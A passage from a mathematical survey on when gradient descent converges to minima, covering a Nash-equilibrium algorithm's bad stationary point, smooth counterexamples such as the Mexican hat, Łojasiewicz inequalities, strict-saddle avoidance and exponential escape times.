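(1 − t)(0.3393 + 0.6607t)

This rises from 0.3393 to about 0.378 at t ≈ 0.243 and then falls to zero at t = 1. Every other path from the bad point to the equilibrium also reaches at least 0.378. If both players start with at least 95% on their first strategy, f is below 0.373, so the descent cannot climb high enough to reach the equilibrium. With high enough precision, it ends near the bad point. About six in a million uniformly random starts meet the 95% condition. The full region of attraction is larger, but the calculation does not show by how much.

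### Whether the final output is also bad

Deng and colleagues go further and state that the algorithm's final output has regret 0.3393 with positive probability. This depends on their dual solution, which mixes rows 2 and 3 in w and columns 2 and 3 in z. With these strategies, the second phase cannot improve on 0.3393.

But the dual has many solutions at this point. In one of them, w is row 2 and z is column 2, and the second phase then returns the exact equilibrium. Chen and colleagues note that the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, returns a corner of the set of solutions. In this game the set has four corners, of which two lead to the equilibrium and two to a regret of about 0.327. The descent can therefore stop at its worst case from a random start, but an output of 0.3393 also requires the solver to choose an unfavourable dual solution.

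In the 19 million runs, Chen and colleagues recorded the regret after the second phase, so a run that stopped at a bad point and then jumped to an equilibrium would count as a success. The results therefore show how rarely the whole algorithm fails on these games, not how often the descent gets stuck.

### Small changes in the payoffs

The payoffs in the table are rounded to four decimals, which raises the question of whether the bad point survives small changes to the game. Deng and colleagues call this kind of survival parametric stability. Suppose f depends on a parameter r as well as on x, and x\* is stationary when r = r₀. Then x\* is parametric-stable if the following holds:

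for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every r within δ of r₀, some stationary point lies within ε of x\* and has a value within ε of the original one.

Unlike convergence stability, this definition does not involve an optimiser.

The function x³ − λx on the interval from −1 to 1 has a stationary point at the origin when λ = 0, but this point is not parametric-stable. When λ is slightly positive, there are two stationary points nearby, at ±√(λ/3). When λ is negative, however close to zero, the derivative 3x² − λ is positive everywhere, so there is no stationary point near the origin. The only stationary point is then x = −1, where the only permitted direction leads uphill.

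By contrast, the function |x|³ − λx has a minimum at the origin when λ = 0, and changing λ only moves it. The minimum is at 0.01 when λ = 0.0003 and at −0.01 when λ = −0.0003.

Isolated minima are parametric-stable whenever a small change in the parameter changes f by only a small amount everywhere. The proof again uses a ring around the minimum x\* on which f is higher than at x\*. After a small enough change in the parameter, this is still true, so f still has a minimum inside the ring. For piecewise analytic functions that meet this condition, every convergence-stable point is therefore parametric-stable.

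The converse is false, because a parametric-stable point can be a saddle that iterates escape. The function x² − y² − λx has a saddle at (λ/2, 0) for every λ. This saddle is parametric-stable, since a small change in λ moves it only slightly, but iterates that start just off it in the y direction escape. Deng and colleagues write that saddle points are usually not parametric-stable, but the saddles in their examples are degenerate.

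The game's bad stationary point is parametric-stable, so rounding the payoffs barely changes it. Every game with payoffs close enough to those in the table has a stationary point near row 1 and column 1, with regret close to 0.3393.

### How often such games occur

Chen and colleagues tested stability numerically on randomly generated tight instances. They started the algorithm from random points within 0.01 of the bad point and counted the point as stable only if every run ended within 0.01 of it.

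| Size of game | Tight instances tested | Stable | Starts per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1,000 | 752 | 64 |
| 5 × 5 | 600 | 101 | 256 |
| 7 × 7 | 300 | 32 | 576 |
| 10 × 10 | 150 | 0 | 1,296 |
| 15 × 15 | 80 | 0 | 3,136 |
| 20 × 20 | 50 | 0 | 5,776 |

Part of the decline may come from the test, because larger games had more starts and a single escape was enough for a game to fail. The figures also cover only games that a program built to be tight, and neither paper estimates how common such games are otherwise. On the games of GAMUT, a standard collection of test games, the algorithm always finishes with a regret far below 0.3393.

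Even a stable bad point is easy to avoid by restarting. For each of the 885 stable instances, Chen and colleagues ran the algorithm again from random points outside the small ball. In each game, at most two of these runs failed to find a better solution. Chen and colleagues recommend perturbing a bad solution slightly and continuing, then restarting from further away if the algorithm returns to it.

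### Better guarantees

Deligkas and colleagues lowered the guarantee to 1/3 + δ in 2022, for any positive constant δ. They kept the descent but added more candidate strategies to the second phase, including best replies to mixtures of the stationary and dual strategies. Chen and colleagues later adapted their construction to show that 1/3 is exact for this algorithm too.

*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026), which appeared in October, gives the best current guarantee, about 0.30954 + δ. The work used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to explore new algorithms. In the same month, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also went below 1/3 for games in which the two players have interchangeable roles.

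This progress probably has a limit. Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a widely used type of complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regrets below some very small constant. The proof does not give the constant's value.

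## Smooth functions whose minima do not hold the iterates

The regret function of the Nash equilibrium algorithm is piecewise analytic. The rule that isolated minima attract nearby iterates can fail for functions that have derivatives of every order but are not analytic. Iterates may move away from a minimum of such a function, and they may stay near a point that is not a minimum.

The usual ingredient of such functions is

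g(y) = e^(−1/y²) for y ≠ 0, and g(0) = 0

Every derivative of g is zero at the origin, so its Taylor series there is zero, although g is positive everywhere else. Near the origin g is extremely flat, with g(0.2) about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The function sin(1/y²) oscillates infinitely often near 0 and has no limit there, but g is so flat that their product is infinitely differentiable. Absil and Kurdyka used such products to build three functions whose minima and stable points do not coincide.

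### A minimum that gradient flow leaves for infinity

Their first function is

f(x, y) = g(y)(1 + y² + sin(1/y²)) / (1 + x²)

The function is zero on the x-axis and positive everywhere else, so every point of the axis, including the origin, is a minimum. The sine term creates infinitely many grooves parallel to the axis, packed more and more closely as they approach it. The factor 1/(1 + x²) makes the floor of each groove slope gently down as x moves away from zero.

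Suppose gradient flow starts at (x₀, y₀), with both coordinates positive and as small as we like. For positive y, the derivative of f in the y direction has the same sign as

m(y) = 1 + sin(1/y²) − cos(1/y²) + y² + y⁴

The first three terms together swing as low as 1 − √2, so m changes sign infinitely often as y approaches 0. Some y₁ between 0 and y₀ therefore has m(y₁) = 0. On the line y = y₁ the flow is purely horizontal, so the path cannot cross it, and y stays above y₁. Meanwhile x increases at a rate of at least

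2x g(y₁)y₁² / (1 + x²)²

This is positive for every x > 0, so x grows without limit. By symmetry, the same happens from every starting point not on a coordinate axis. Gradient flow therefore leaves this minimum from almost every starting point, although the function values still tend to the minimum value of zero.

The escape is very slow. In the outermost groove, at y ≈ 0.447, the flow takes about 1,100 units of time to get from x = 0.1 to x = 1, and about 800,000 to reach x = 10. In the groove at y ≈ 0.166, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ units to reach x = 1. Gradient descent with step size 1 in double-precision arithmetic would not move along that groove, because each change in x is so small that it is rounded away.

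### A stable point that is not a minimum

The second function has one variable:

f(x) = g(x) sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0, and f(0) = 0

The function f takes negative values arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not a local minimum. But f has a stationary point close to 1/(nπ) for every large whole number n, and another at the mirror position on the left. In one dimension, gradient flow cannot pass a stationary point. A path that starts between two neighbouring stationary points stays between them, so the origin is still Lyapunov stable.

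Gradient descent with a step size below 1/L behaves the same way. The map from one iterate to the next is then increasing and fixes stationary points, so no iterate can jump over one.

In the lecture notes *Gradient Systems*, Rauch uses x²⁸ sin(1/x) for the same purpose. This function has only finitely many continuous derivatives at the origin, but its formula does not include the exponential.

This point holds the iterates only in the weak sense that they stay nearby. It is not a local minimum, so it is not convergence-stable.

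### A strict minimum that no other start reaches

The third function has a minimum at the origin and no other local minimum:

f(x) = ∫₀^|x| g(u)(1 + sin(1/u²)) du

At distance x from the origin, the function rises outwards with slope g(x)(1 + sin(1/x²)). The slope is never negative, but it is zero whenever 1/x² equals 3π/2 plus a multiple of 2π. The largest such distances are about 0.461, 0.302, 0.241 and 0.206, and the rest accumulate at the origin. The function has an inflection point at each of these distances, as x³ does at the origin.

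Gradient flow from 0.4 moves inwards and converges to 0.302, and from 0.3 it converges to 0.241. It converges to the minimum at the origin only if it starts there. The origin is Lyapunov stable because no trajectory moves outwards, but it is not asymptotically stable.

The origin is an isolated local minimum of the smooth function f, but it is not convergence-stable. A method that starts at 0.241 is already at a stationary point and may stop there, whatever its precision, and such points exist arbitrarily close to the origin. The criterion "isolated local minimum" can therefore fail for smooth functions too, although Deng and colleagues write that convergence stability is qualitatively nontrivial only for functions that are both nonsmooth and nonconvex.

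The claim is right about convex functions. If a convex function has a single minimum x\*, then a δ-stationary point within distance r of x\* has a value within δr of the lowest value. As δ shrinks, such points must approach x\*.

The part about smoothness holds if x\* has no other stationary points nearby. When the gradient is continuous, points whose slopes tend to zero can accumulate only at a stationary point, and x\* is the only one nearby. If the function has kinks, even this stronger isolation is not enough.

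### Nearly flat places beside a sharp minimum

Deng and colleagues show this with a function built from differentiable pieces and a minimum operation:

f(x) = min{0, x² sin(1/x)} − ∫₀ˣ 2u sin(1/u) du + |x|

At the origin it rises at rate 1 on both sides, like |x|. For x between 0 and 1/π, its slope is

- 1 − cos(1/x) where sin(1/x) is negative;
- 1 − 2x sin(1/x) where sin(1/x) is positive.

Both expressions are positive there, so f increases away from the origin, but the first expression comes arbitrarily close to zero. At x = 1/(2π − t), for small positive t, the slope is 1 − cos t. With t = 0.1, the slope is 0.005 at x ≈ 0.162, and a smaller t gives a smaller slope slightly further left. For every δ, some δ-stationary points therefore lie more than 0.159 from the minimum. The same happens just to the right of 1/(4π), 1/(6π) and so on, so choosing a smaller neighbourhood does not help. The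 convergence lemma fails, and the minimum is not convergence-stable.

The point 1/(2π), about 0.159, is limit stationary but not stationary, because the slope of f tends to zero as x approaches the point from the right, while f falls at rate 1 as x moves left from it. Under Frank Clarke's broader definition, which is common for functions with kinks, a point is stationary if zero is an average of limits of nearby gradients. The point 1/(2π) meets this condition, so the minimum is not isolated from other stationary points in Clarke's sense.

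In a second example, Deng and colleagues use infinitely differentiable pieces. For x > 0 they set

h(x) = e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

g′(x) = x⁻²e^(−1/x)(sin(1/x) − 1)

where g now stands for a different function with g(0) = 0, and they define f(x) = min{0, h(|x|)} − g(|x|). They state that the origin is the only stationary point between −1 and 1. This is a mistake. Where h is positive, the slope is x⁻²e^(−1/x)(1 − sin(1/x)), which vanishes at 2/π, 2/(5π), 2/(9π) and so on. The example still disproves the lemma for infinitely differentiable pieces, since the origin is the only local minimum, but the third function of Absil and Kurdyka does so without kinks.

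A small change to the bracket in g′, making it sin(1/x) + cos(1/x) − 2, restores the stronger claim. The slope is then at least (2 − √2) times x⁻²e^(−1/x) where h is positive, and equals 2(1 − cos(1/x)) times the same factor where h is negative. The origin becomes the only stationary point, but points of arbitrarily small slope still lie at fixed distances from it.

### Descent that circles for ever

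Gradient flow can also stay bounded and never settle, as in Curry's sketch. Absil and colleagues gave a function of this kind with an explicit formula, known as the Mexican hat. In polar coordinates (r, θ), it is

f(r, θ) = e^(−1/(1 − r²)) [1 − A(r) sin(θ − 1/(1 − r²))] for r < 1

A(r) = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

and f = 0 for r ≥ 1. It is infinitely differentiable. Since A is below 1, f is positive inside the unit circle, so every point of the circle is a minimum.

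Consider the spiral θ = 1/(1 − r²), on which the sine is zero. There the partial derivatives of f give the flow

dr/dt = e^(−θ) · 2r(1 − r²)² / (4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

dθ/dt = e^(−θ) · 4r² / (4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dθ/dr = 2r/(1 − r²)², which is the derivative of 1/(1 − r²). A path that starts on the spiral therefore stays on it. As r tends to 1, θ grows without limit, and the path comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle infinitely often. None of these minima is Lyapunov stable, because some paths that start arbitrarily close to one later travel to the opposite side of the circle.

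On the spiral, f equals e^(−θ), so each full turn divides f by e^(2π), or about 535. Close to the circle, each turn also takes about 535 times as long as the one before. The gradient norm there nearly equals f, so an optimiser that follows the spiral and stops at a gradient norm of 10⁻⁶ would make only about two turns.

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that gradient descent iterates can also follow a path of infinite length on the Mexican hat. For some methods, even convexity does not guarantee convergence. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) gives convex functions of two variables, with as many continuous derivatives as one likes, on which gradient descent with exact line search stays bounded but does not converge.

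### How analyticity bounds the length of the path

All of these failures need a gradient that is too small for the height still to be lost. The Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out in some neighbourhood of every point z of an analytic function, with constants c > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 that depend on z:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c|f(x) − f(z)|^α

Near the origin, the slope of f(x) = x² has size 2|x| = 2f^(1/2), so c = 2 and α = 1/2. For f(x) = x⁴, the size is 4|x|³ = 4f^(3/4), so α = 3/4. Flatter minima have exponents closer to 1. At a minimum, the inequality with α = 1/2 is a local form of the PL condition.

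Every stationary point in the neighbourhood therefore has the same function value as z. The three functions of Absil and Kurdyka lack this property, because each has stationary points with other values arbitrarily close to the origin.

The inequality limits how far gradient flow can travel. Take f(z) = 0 and let s be the distance travelled along the path. Since the flow follows the steepest descent, f falls at rate ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance. As long as f is positive and the path stays in the neighbourhood,

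df/ds = −‖∇f‖ ≤ −c f^α

By the chain rule, f^(1−α) then falls at a rate of at least c(1 − α). Integrating from one point of the path to a later one gives

length ≤ [f(start)^(1−α) − f(end)^(1−α)] / (c(1 − α))

For x² and x⁴, the bound for the whole path from x is exactly |x|, the true distance to the minimum.

The exponent α must be strictly below 1. On the Mexican hat, the gradient norm along the spiral is close to f, which corresponds to α = 1. The same integration then gives the logarithm of f, which tends to minus infinity as f tends to zero and so allows a path of infinite length.

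Absil and Kurdyka used the length bound to prove that for analytic functions, the Lyapunov stable points of gradient flow are exactly the local minima. They first take a local minimum z and a ball of radius ε around it in which f is never below f(z) and the inequality holds. By continuity, the length bound is below ε/2 for all starting points close enough to z. Paths from those that also lie within ε/2 of z are too short to leave the ball. These paths have finite length, so each converges to a point. That point is stationary, so it has the same value as z and is also a local minimum.

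Suppose z is stationary but not a local minimum. Then there are starting points arbitrarily close to z where f is below f(z). If a path from such a point stayed in a small ball around z, it would approach the stationary points in that ball, where f equals f(z). But f starts below f(z) and never rises along the path, so the path must leave the ball.

The table compares smooth and analytic functions under gradient flow.

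| Stationary point | Infinitely differentiable function | Analytic function |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum, not isolated | may be unstable | Lyapunov stable, not asymptotically |
| Isolated local minimum | Lyapunov stable, perhaps not asymptotically | asymptotically stable |
| Local minimum with no other stationary point nearby | asymptotically stable | asymptotically stable |
| Not a local minimum | may be Lyapunov stable | unstable |

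For analytic functions, the second and third rows describe the same points, because an isolated minimum has no other stationary points close by.

Josz and Ouyang (2025) prove in *Reachability of gradient descent* that the length bound also holds for gradient descent if its right-hand side is divided by 1 − Lη/2. With a step size η of at most 1/L, this makes the bound at most twice as large.

Absil and colleagues originally stated that local minima of analytic functions are stable for every method that satisfies their descent condition. In an erratum, they credit Quentin Rebjock with finding the error. A long step can leave the neighbourhood of a local minimum and land where the function is lower than at the minimum. They repair the result by assuming either that the minimum is global or that the steps shrink to zero near it.

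### Whether such functions arise in practice

In slides from 2004, Absil and colleagues remark that descent algorithms converge to single points in practice and that there are very few counterexamples. The functions above were all designed as counterexamples, and each oscillates infinitely often within a bounded region.

This oscillation, more than the lack of analyticity, keeps the iterates from settling at a minimum. Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues, in *Characterizations of Lojasiewicz inequalities and applications*, note that e^(−1/x²) violates the Łojasiewicz inequality at 0. Its minimum nevertheless attracts gradient flow from both sides. Kurdyka's more general inequality covers this function. It allows the function values to be rescaled by an increasing function φ, and requires the slope of φ(f(x)) to be at least 1 wherever f is slightly above its minimum value. For f(x) = e^(−1/x²),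 the choice φ(t) = 1/√(ln(1/t)) turns f into |x|, whose slope is exactly 1.

Kurdyka proved his inequality for differentiable functions that are definable in an o-minimal structure. This is a family of sets, closed under the usual operations of geometry and logic, whose members on the real line are all finite unions of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph is in the family. A definable function of one variable cannot switch between rising and falling infinitely often, which excludes the constructions above.

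Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, find that nearly all common activation functions (the nonlinear units of a neural network) and loss functions are definable. Polynomial equations and inequalities are enough to define max(0, t) and the squared error, while the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent also need the exponential. Sums, products and compositions of functions definable in the same structure are also definable, so a network's training objective inherits the property. Lai and Song (2025), in *On the diameter of subgradient sequences in o-minimal structures*, write that all objectives of interest in deep learning appear to be subanalytic, which makes them definable on bounded regions.

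The sine function on the whole real line is not definable, because it has infinitely many zeros. It is still analytic, so a smooth network with sine units satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality near every point. But without definability, there may be no control over paths that run off to infinity. These paths matter for classifiers whose loss keeps falling as the weights grow, where the question is whether the direction of the weight vector settles. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) builds a variant of the Mexican hat into an infinitely differentiable model of this kind, and the direction of the weight vector then circles for ever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) describes definability as the standard way to rule this out.

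In *On the gradient conjecture at infinity*, Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2026) proved in November that the total turning of a gradient flow path, as seen from any fixed point, is finite for every continuously differentiable definable function. This holds whether the path converges or escapes to infinity, and it covers networks with continuously differentiable definable activations and losses.

If a path converges, the result also rules out endless spiralling round the limit. René Thom conjectured this for analytic functions, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved it in 2000. Infinite differentiability is again not enough. *Non-sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture* (Gruen, 2024) constructs a function on which gradient flow converges to the origin while its angle grows like ln ln(1/r). A numerical computation would not show the spiral, because a path starting from r = 1/2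 completes its first turn at a radius of about 10⁻¹⁶¹.

Many of the other effects are similarly small. For the third function of Absil and Kurdyka, every slope within 0.2 of the minimum is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so an optimiser with ordinary precision would stop there even without inflection points.

Nearly flat places like those of Deng and colleagues are a more practical concern, because a function needs only one of them to stall an optimiser, and analytic functions can have many. For example, let f be the function with f(0) = 0 and derivative

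f′(x) = x(1.001 + sin(1/(x² + 0.01)))

The function is analytic, and the origin is its only stationary point, so the origin is convergence-stable. But the sine equals −1 at 16 points on each side of the origin, where the slope drops to |x|/1000. An optimiser with δ = 0.001 may stop at any of these points, as far as 0.45 from the minimum.

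## Saddle points with a direction of negative curvature

The gradient is zero at a saddle point and changes gradually around it, so every saddle of a smooth function lies in a nearly flat region where an optimiser can stall. At a strict saddle, the function also curves downwards in at least one direction. The argument of Deng and colleagues shows that some starts near a saddle must lead elsewhere, but not how many. Under gradient descent, almost every start near a strict saddle leads elsewhere. In bad cases, though, the time needed to leave grows exponentially with the number of saddles along the way.

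### Leaving the saddle of x² − y²

On f(x, y) = x² − y², one step of gradient descent with step size η = ¼ turns (x, y) into (x/2, 3y/2). Starting from (1, 10⁻⁶), y takes 35 steps to reach 1, and by then x has shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Gradient descent converges to the saddle point at (0, 0) only if it starts on the line y = 0.

Starting ten times closer to the line y = 0 adds only about 5.7 steps. If y starts at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, the iterates take three steps on average to reach |y| = 1, and fewer than one start in a million takes more than 35.

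An optimiser that stops when the slope is small can return a point near the saddle. The iterates from (1, 10⁻⁶) come within 0.00023 of the saddle at step 13. With a slope threshold of δ = 0.001, the optimiser would stop at step 11, at about (0.0005, 0.00009), even though f would fall without limit if the iterates continued.

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes two simple ways to make the escape slow: draw the starting value of y from an extremely thin band around zero, or put a long slope in front of the saddle. For the slope, suppose f is −4x + y² to the left of x = −2. With η = ¼, each step on the slope moves x one unit to the right and halves y. Gradient descent started R units away reaches the saddle with y reduced by a factor of about 2^R, and then needs about 1.7R steps to leave. A very long delay therefore requires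 a very distant start, and Du and colleagues consider both set-ups unlikely in practice.

### The whole plane of starts

A function from Yurii Nesterov's textbook shows where the iterates go after they leave:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. One step of gradient descent gives

x becomes (1 − η)x

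y becomes (1 + η)y − ηy³

In *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, Schaeffer and McCalla (2019) work through the case η = 0.1 on the strip where |y| is below √(11/3), or about 1.915. Iterates that start in the strip stay there. They converge to the upper minimum if their initial y is positive, to the lower minimum if it is negative, and to the saddle if it is zero.

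Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, state that the same is true of the whole plane, except that some starts diverge. They overlook the lines y = ±√((1 + η)/η), which for η = 0.1 are at about ±3.32. A start on either line lands on the x-axis after one step and then converges to the saddle. Starts at y ≈ ±4.32 land on those lines, starts at ±4.53 land on the lines at ±4.32, and so on, with the lines approaching ±√21, or about ±4.58. Starts beyond ±√21 diverge. Although there are infinitely many of these separate lines, together they have no area, so gradient descent still avoids the saddle from almost every start.

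### Why the exceptional starts have no volume

The general proof starts with runs that stay close to a strict saddle, then traces them back to their starting points. Let g(x) = x − η∇f(x) be the map from one iterate to the next. Near a stationary point, g multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by about 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. This factor is greater than 1 when λ is negative.

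If f is quadratic, the iterates stay near the saddle only when the starting displacement has no component along the directions with negative λ. These starting points form a flat subspace of lower dimension than the whole space, like a line in the plane, so they have zero volume.

For other functions, the subspace becomes a curved set. On ½x² − ½y² + x²y, for example, the starting points near the origin that converge to it lie on a curve close to the parabola y = x²/(3 − η). In general, the centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems guarantees that every strict saddle has a neighbourhood B and a set W of zero volume such that any run that never leaves B lies in W.

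A run that converges to the saddle may start far away, but from some step T onward it stays in B. Its starting point is therefore in the set of points that T steps of g map into W, called a preimage of W. For example, the lines at y ≈ ±3.32 are a preimage of the x-axis.

These preimages also have zero volume, provided that g never maps a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. This holds if f is L-smooth and η is below 1/L, because all the factors 1 − ηλ are then positive, so g stretches or shrinks small regions but never flattens them. Since T can be any whole number, the exceptional starts lie in a countable union of sets of zero volume, which also has zero volume.

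Lee and colleagues proved the theorem in this way in 2016 for step sizes below 1/L. Their proof treats one saddle at a time, so it extends to all the strict saddles together only if there are countably many, which is true when the saddles are isolated. The saddles of f(x, y, z) = x² − y² fill the z-axis, so the proof does not apply to this function.

Panageas and Piliouras (2016) removed this restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. Their argument for a neighbourhood B of one saddle also applies to runs that converge to other saddles inside B. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles, even when the saddles form a continuum. The paper also replaces the requirement that f be L-smooth everywhere with a bound on the curvature in a convex region that the iterates never leave, such as the strip in the example above. The curvature of Nesterov's function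 has no upper bound over the whole plane.

The two groups' joint paper, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extends the result to coordinate descent, mirror descent and several other methods. One of these, the proximal point method, moves from x to the point z that minimises f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2η). It multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by 1/(1 + ηλ), which again exceeds 1 for negative λ when η is below 1/L. On x² − y² with η = ¼, each step doubles y and reduces x by a third.

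### Longer steps and line searches

With a step size of exactly 1/L the theorem can fail. Schaeffer and McCalla give the example

f(x, y) = ¼y² − q(y)x²

where q is a smooth function that equals 1 for y up to 10 and −1 for y from 30 upwards. The origin is a strict saddle. Close to the y-axis L is 2, so take η = ½. If y is at least 30, one step turns (x, y) into (0, ¾y). After that x stays at zero and y shrinks towards zero, so every such start converges to the saddle.

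With η = 0.49, a step in the same region multiplies x by 0.02 instead of zero. The remaining displacement nearly doubles at each step once y is below 10, so the iterates escape. Schaeffer and McCalla proved that any step size below 2/L is safe if the points where 1/η is an eigenvalue of the Hessian have zero volume and include no saddle.

This condition is almost unnecessary. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every fixed step size, however large, on any function with continuous second derivatives, even if its curvature is unbounded.

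The proof considers all pairs of a point x and a step size η. A pair is bad if one of the factors 1 − ηλ is zero, which happens only if η = 1/λ for some eigenvalue λ at x. A function of d variables therefore has at most d bad step sizes at each x, so the bad pairs have zero volume in the space of all pairs. For almost every η, the bad points then have zero volume too, so g does not flatten any region. The proof also uses a stronger version of the centre-stable manifold theorem, which still applies if one of the factors is zero at the saddle itself.

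For some step sizes, gradient descent can converge to a saddle from a large set of starting points. Muşat and Boumal construct a smooth function that equals ½(x² − y²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x² + y²) beyond distance 2. With step size η = 1, gradient descent moves from any point beyond distance 2 to the saddle at the origin in one step. With η = 0.99, it moves from (3, 3) to (0.03, 0.03), and y then grows by a factor of 1.99 per step until the iterates are more than distance 1 from the origin.

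Many implementations choose the step size by backtracking from a fixed initial step, as in the method that Bensaid and colleagues studied. The accepted step can jump when the current point moves slightly, so no single smooth map g describes the method.

Muşat and Boumal therefore modify backtracking so that, when the gradient norm is below a chosen threshold, the next search starts from the last accepted step size instead of the initial one. If a run converges to a strict saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below the threshold, so the step size can no longer grow. It can't keep shrinking either, because backtracking accepts every sufficiently short step. The step size therefore eventually becomes constant, and the argument for fixed steps applies from then on. The earlier step sizes are unknown, but only countably many sequences of them are possible, so the modified method avoids all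 strict saddles for almost every choice of the initial step size. The proof does not cover standard backtracking, where the step size may never become constant.

If f is also analytic, Absil and colleagues' theorem on convergence to a single point applies to the modified method. From almost every starting point, the iterates then either leave every bounded region or converge to a stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The limit may still be a degenerate point, such as x = 0 for f(x) = x³.

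In some problems, avoiding strict saddles is enough to find the best solution. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, give the example of finding the leading eigenvector of a symmetric matrix M by minimising ½‖xxᵀ − M‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of xxᵀ and M. They assume that M has no negative eigenvalues and its largest eigenvalue is strictly greater than the others.

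Suppose M has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The stationary points are (0, 0), (0, ±1) and (±√3, 0), where f equals 5, 4.5 and 0.5 respectively. At (0, 1), the second derivative along the first axis is −4, so this point is a strict saddle. The origin and (0, −1) are also strict saddles. The other two points are the global minima, which lie along the leading eigenvector. Jin and colleagues list several other problems in which, under suitable conditions, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. They include matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a matrix, and phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements of magnitude alone.

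### A chain of saddles

The avoidance theorems do not bound how long the iterates stay near a saddle. A single saddle, such as the one in x² − y², delays most random starts only briefly. Du and colleagues proved that a sequence of saddles can cause far longer delays, because each saddle can push the iterates closer to the points from which they would converge to the next one.

The construction begins with two saddles in the plane. Near the first, at the origin, the function is −ax² + by², with b greater than a. The iterates leave it in the x direction and arrive near (2, 0), where the function is b(x − 2)² − ay² and they can escape only in the y direction. But each step near the first saddle multiplied x by 1 + 2ηa and y by 1 − 2ηb, so y shrank while x grew. If leaving the first saddle took t steps, y needs at least (b/a)t more to grow back. With d variables and d saddles, the iterates leave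 each saddle along a coordinate that shrank near all the previous ones, so the total time grows by a factor of at least 1 + b/a with each saddle.

Suppose, for example, that every saddle in the chain is shaped like x² − y² and η = ¼. The coordinate along which the iterates leave the current saddle then grows by half at each step, while the coordinates for later saddles halve. Let every coordinate start at 0.1, and suppose the iterates leave a saddle when the growing coordinate reaches 1. If we ignore the steps between saddles, leaving the first saddle takes 6 steps. By then the second coordinate has shrunk to about 0.0016, so leaving the second saddle takes 16 steps. The next three saddles take 44, 119 and 322 steps, and ten saddles take about 75,000 in total.

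To get a smooth function on the whole space, Du and colleagues join the quadratic pieces with polynomials, reflect the result in every coordinate so that the saddles are not at the edge of the domain, and extend it outwards. The smoothness constants grow at most polynomially with d. From a uniformly random start in the cube [−1, 1]^d, gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L stays at least a fixed distance from every minimum for exponentially many steps in d. The proof uses a = 1 and b = e, which gives at least (1 + e)^(d−1) steps, or about 136,000 for d = 10 and 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 20. A similar result holds for normally distributed starts.

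Gradient descent can take exponential time even in two dimensions. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranges the saddles like a staircase in the plane, so that the iterates leave them alternately to the right and upwards. While the iterates move right, their vertical displacement from the centre of the next saddle shrinks, and while they move up, their horizontal displacement shrinks. With n saddles, the time is at least of the order of (b/a)ⁿ. The function has a Lipschitz gradient but lacks continuous second derivatives, so it is less smooth than the function Du and colleagues use.

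On a computer, the iterates may never reach the end of such a chain. In the numerical example, the run reaches the seventh saddle after 1,380 steps. Halving the seventh coordinate that many times takes it below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero and gradient descent stays at the saddle permanently. The problem appears sooner if the saddle is not centred at zero. Near 1, double-precision numbers are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so rounding erases a displacement after about 50 halvings. Zuo ran gradient descent on a staircase of nine saddles, with b = 1 and b = 1.5, and rounding left it stuck at one of the saddles. When Zuo added normally distributed noise with variance 0.1 at each step, the method reached the minimum.

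Neither Du and colleagues nor Zuo ran experiments on neural networks, so their results do not show how often training encounters such a chain. The constructions are quite special, because each saddle must shrink the displacement that the iterates need at the next one. In the function of Du and colleagues, the minima also lie outside the cube where the runs start. They expect that minima inside the cube would not help, but have no proof.

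Yann Dauphin and co-authors argued in 2014 that saddles are the main bottleneck in training neural networks, because high-dimensional functions have so many of them. But Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on phase retrieval in which gradient descent reached a local minimum from all 100 random starts. For computing the square root of a matrix, Du and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from every saddle and converges quickly.

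### Perturbed gradient descent

A little noise breaks the chain, because it restores the displacement that the earlier saddles have shrunk. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analyse a method called perturbed gradient descent:

1. Take ordinary gradient steps until the gradient norm falls below a threshold.
2. Record the current point, then move to a uniformly random point in a small ball around it.
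3. Take a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps.
4. If f is now lower than at the recorded point by at least a set amount, continue from step 1. Otherwise, return the recorded point.

The method looks for a point that satisfies two conditions:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ δ, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least −√(ρδ)

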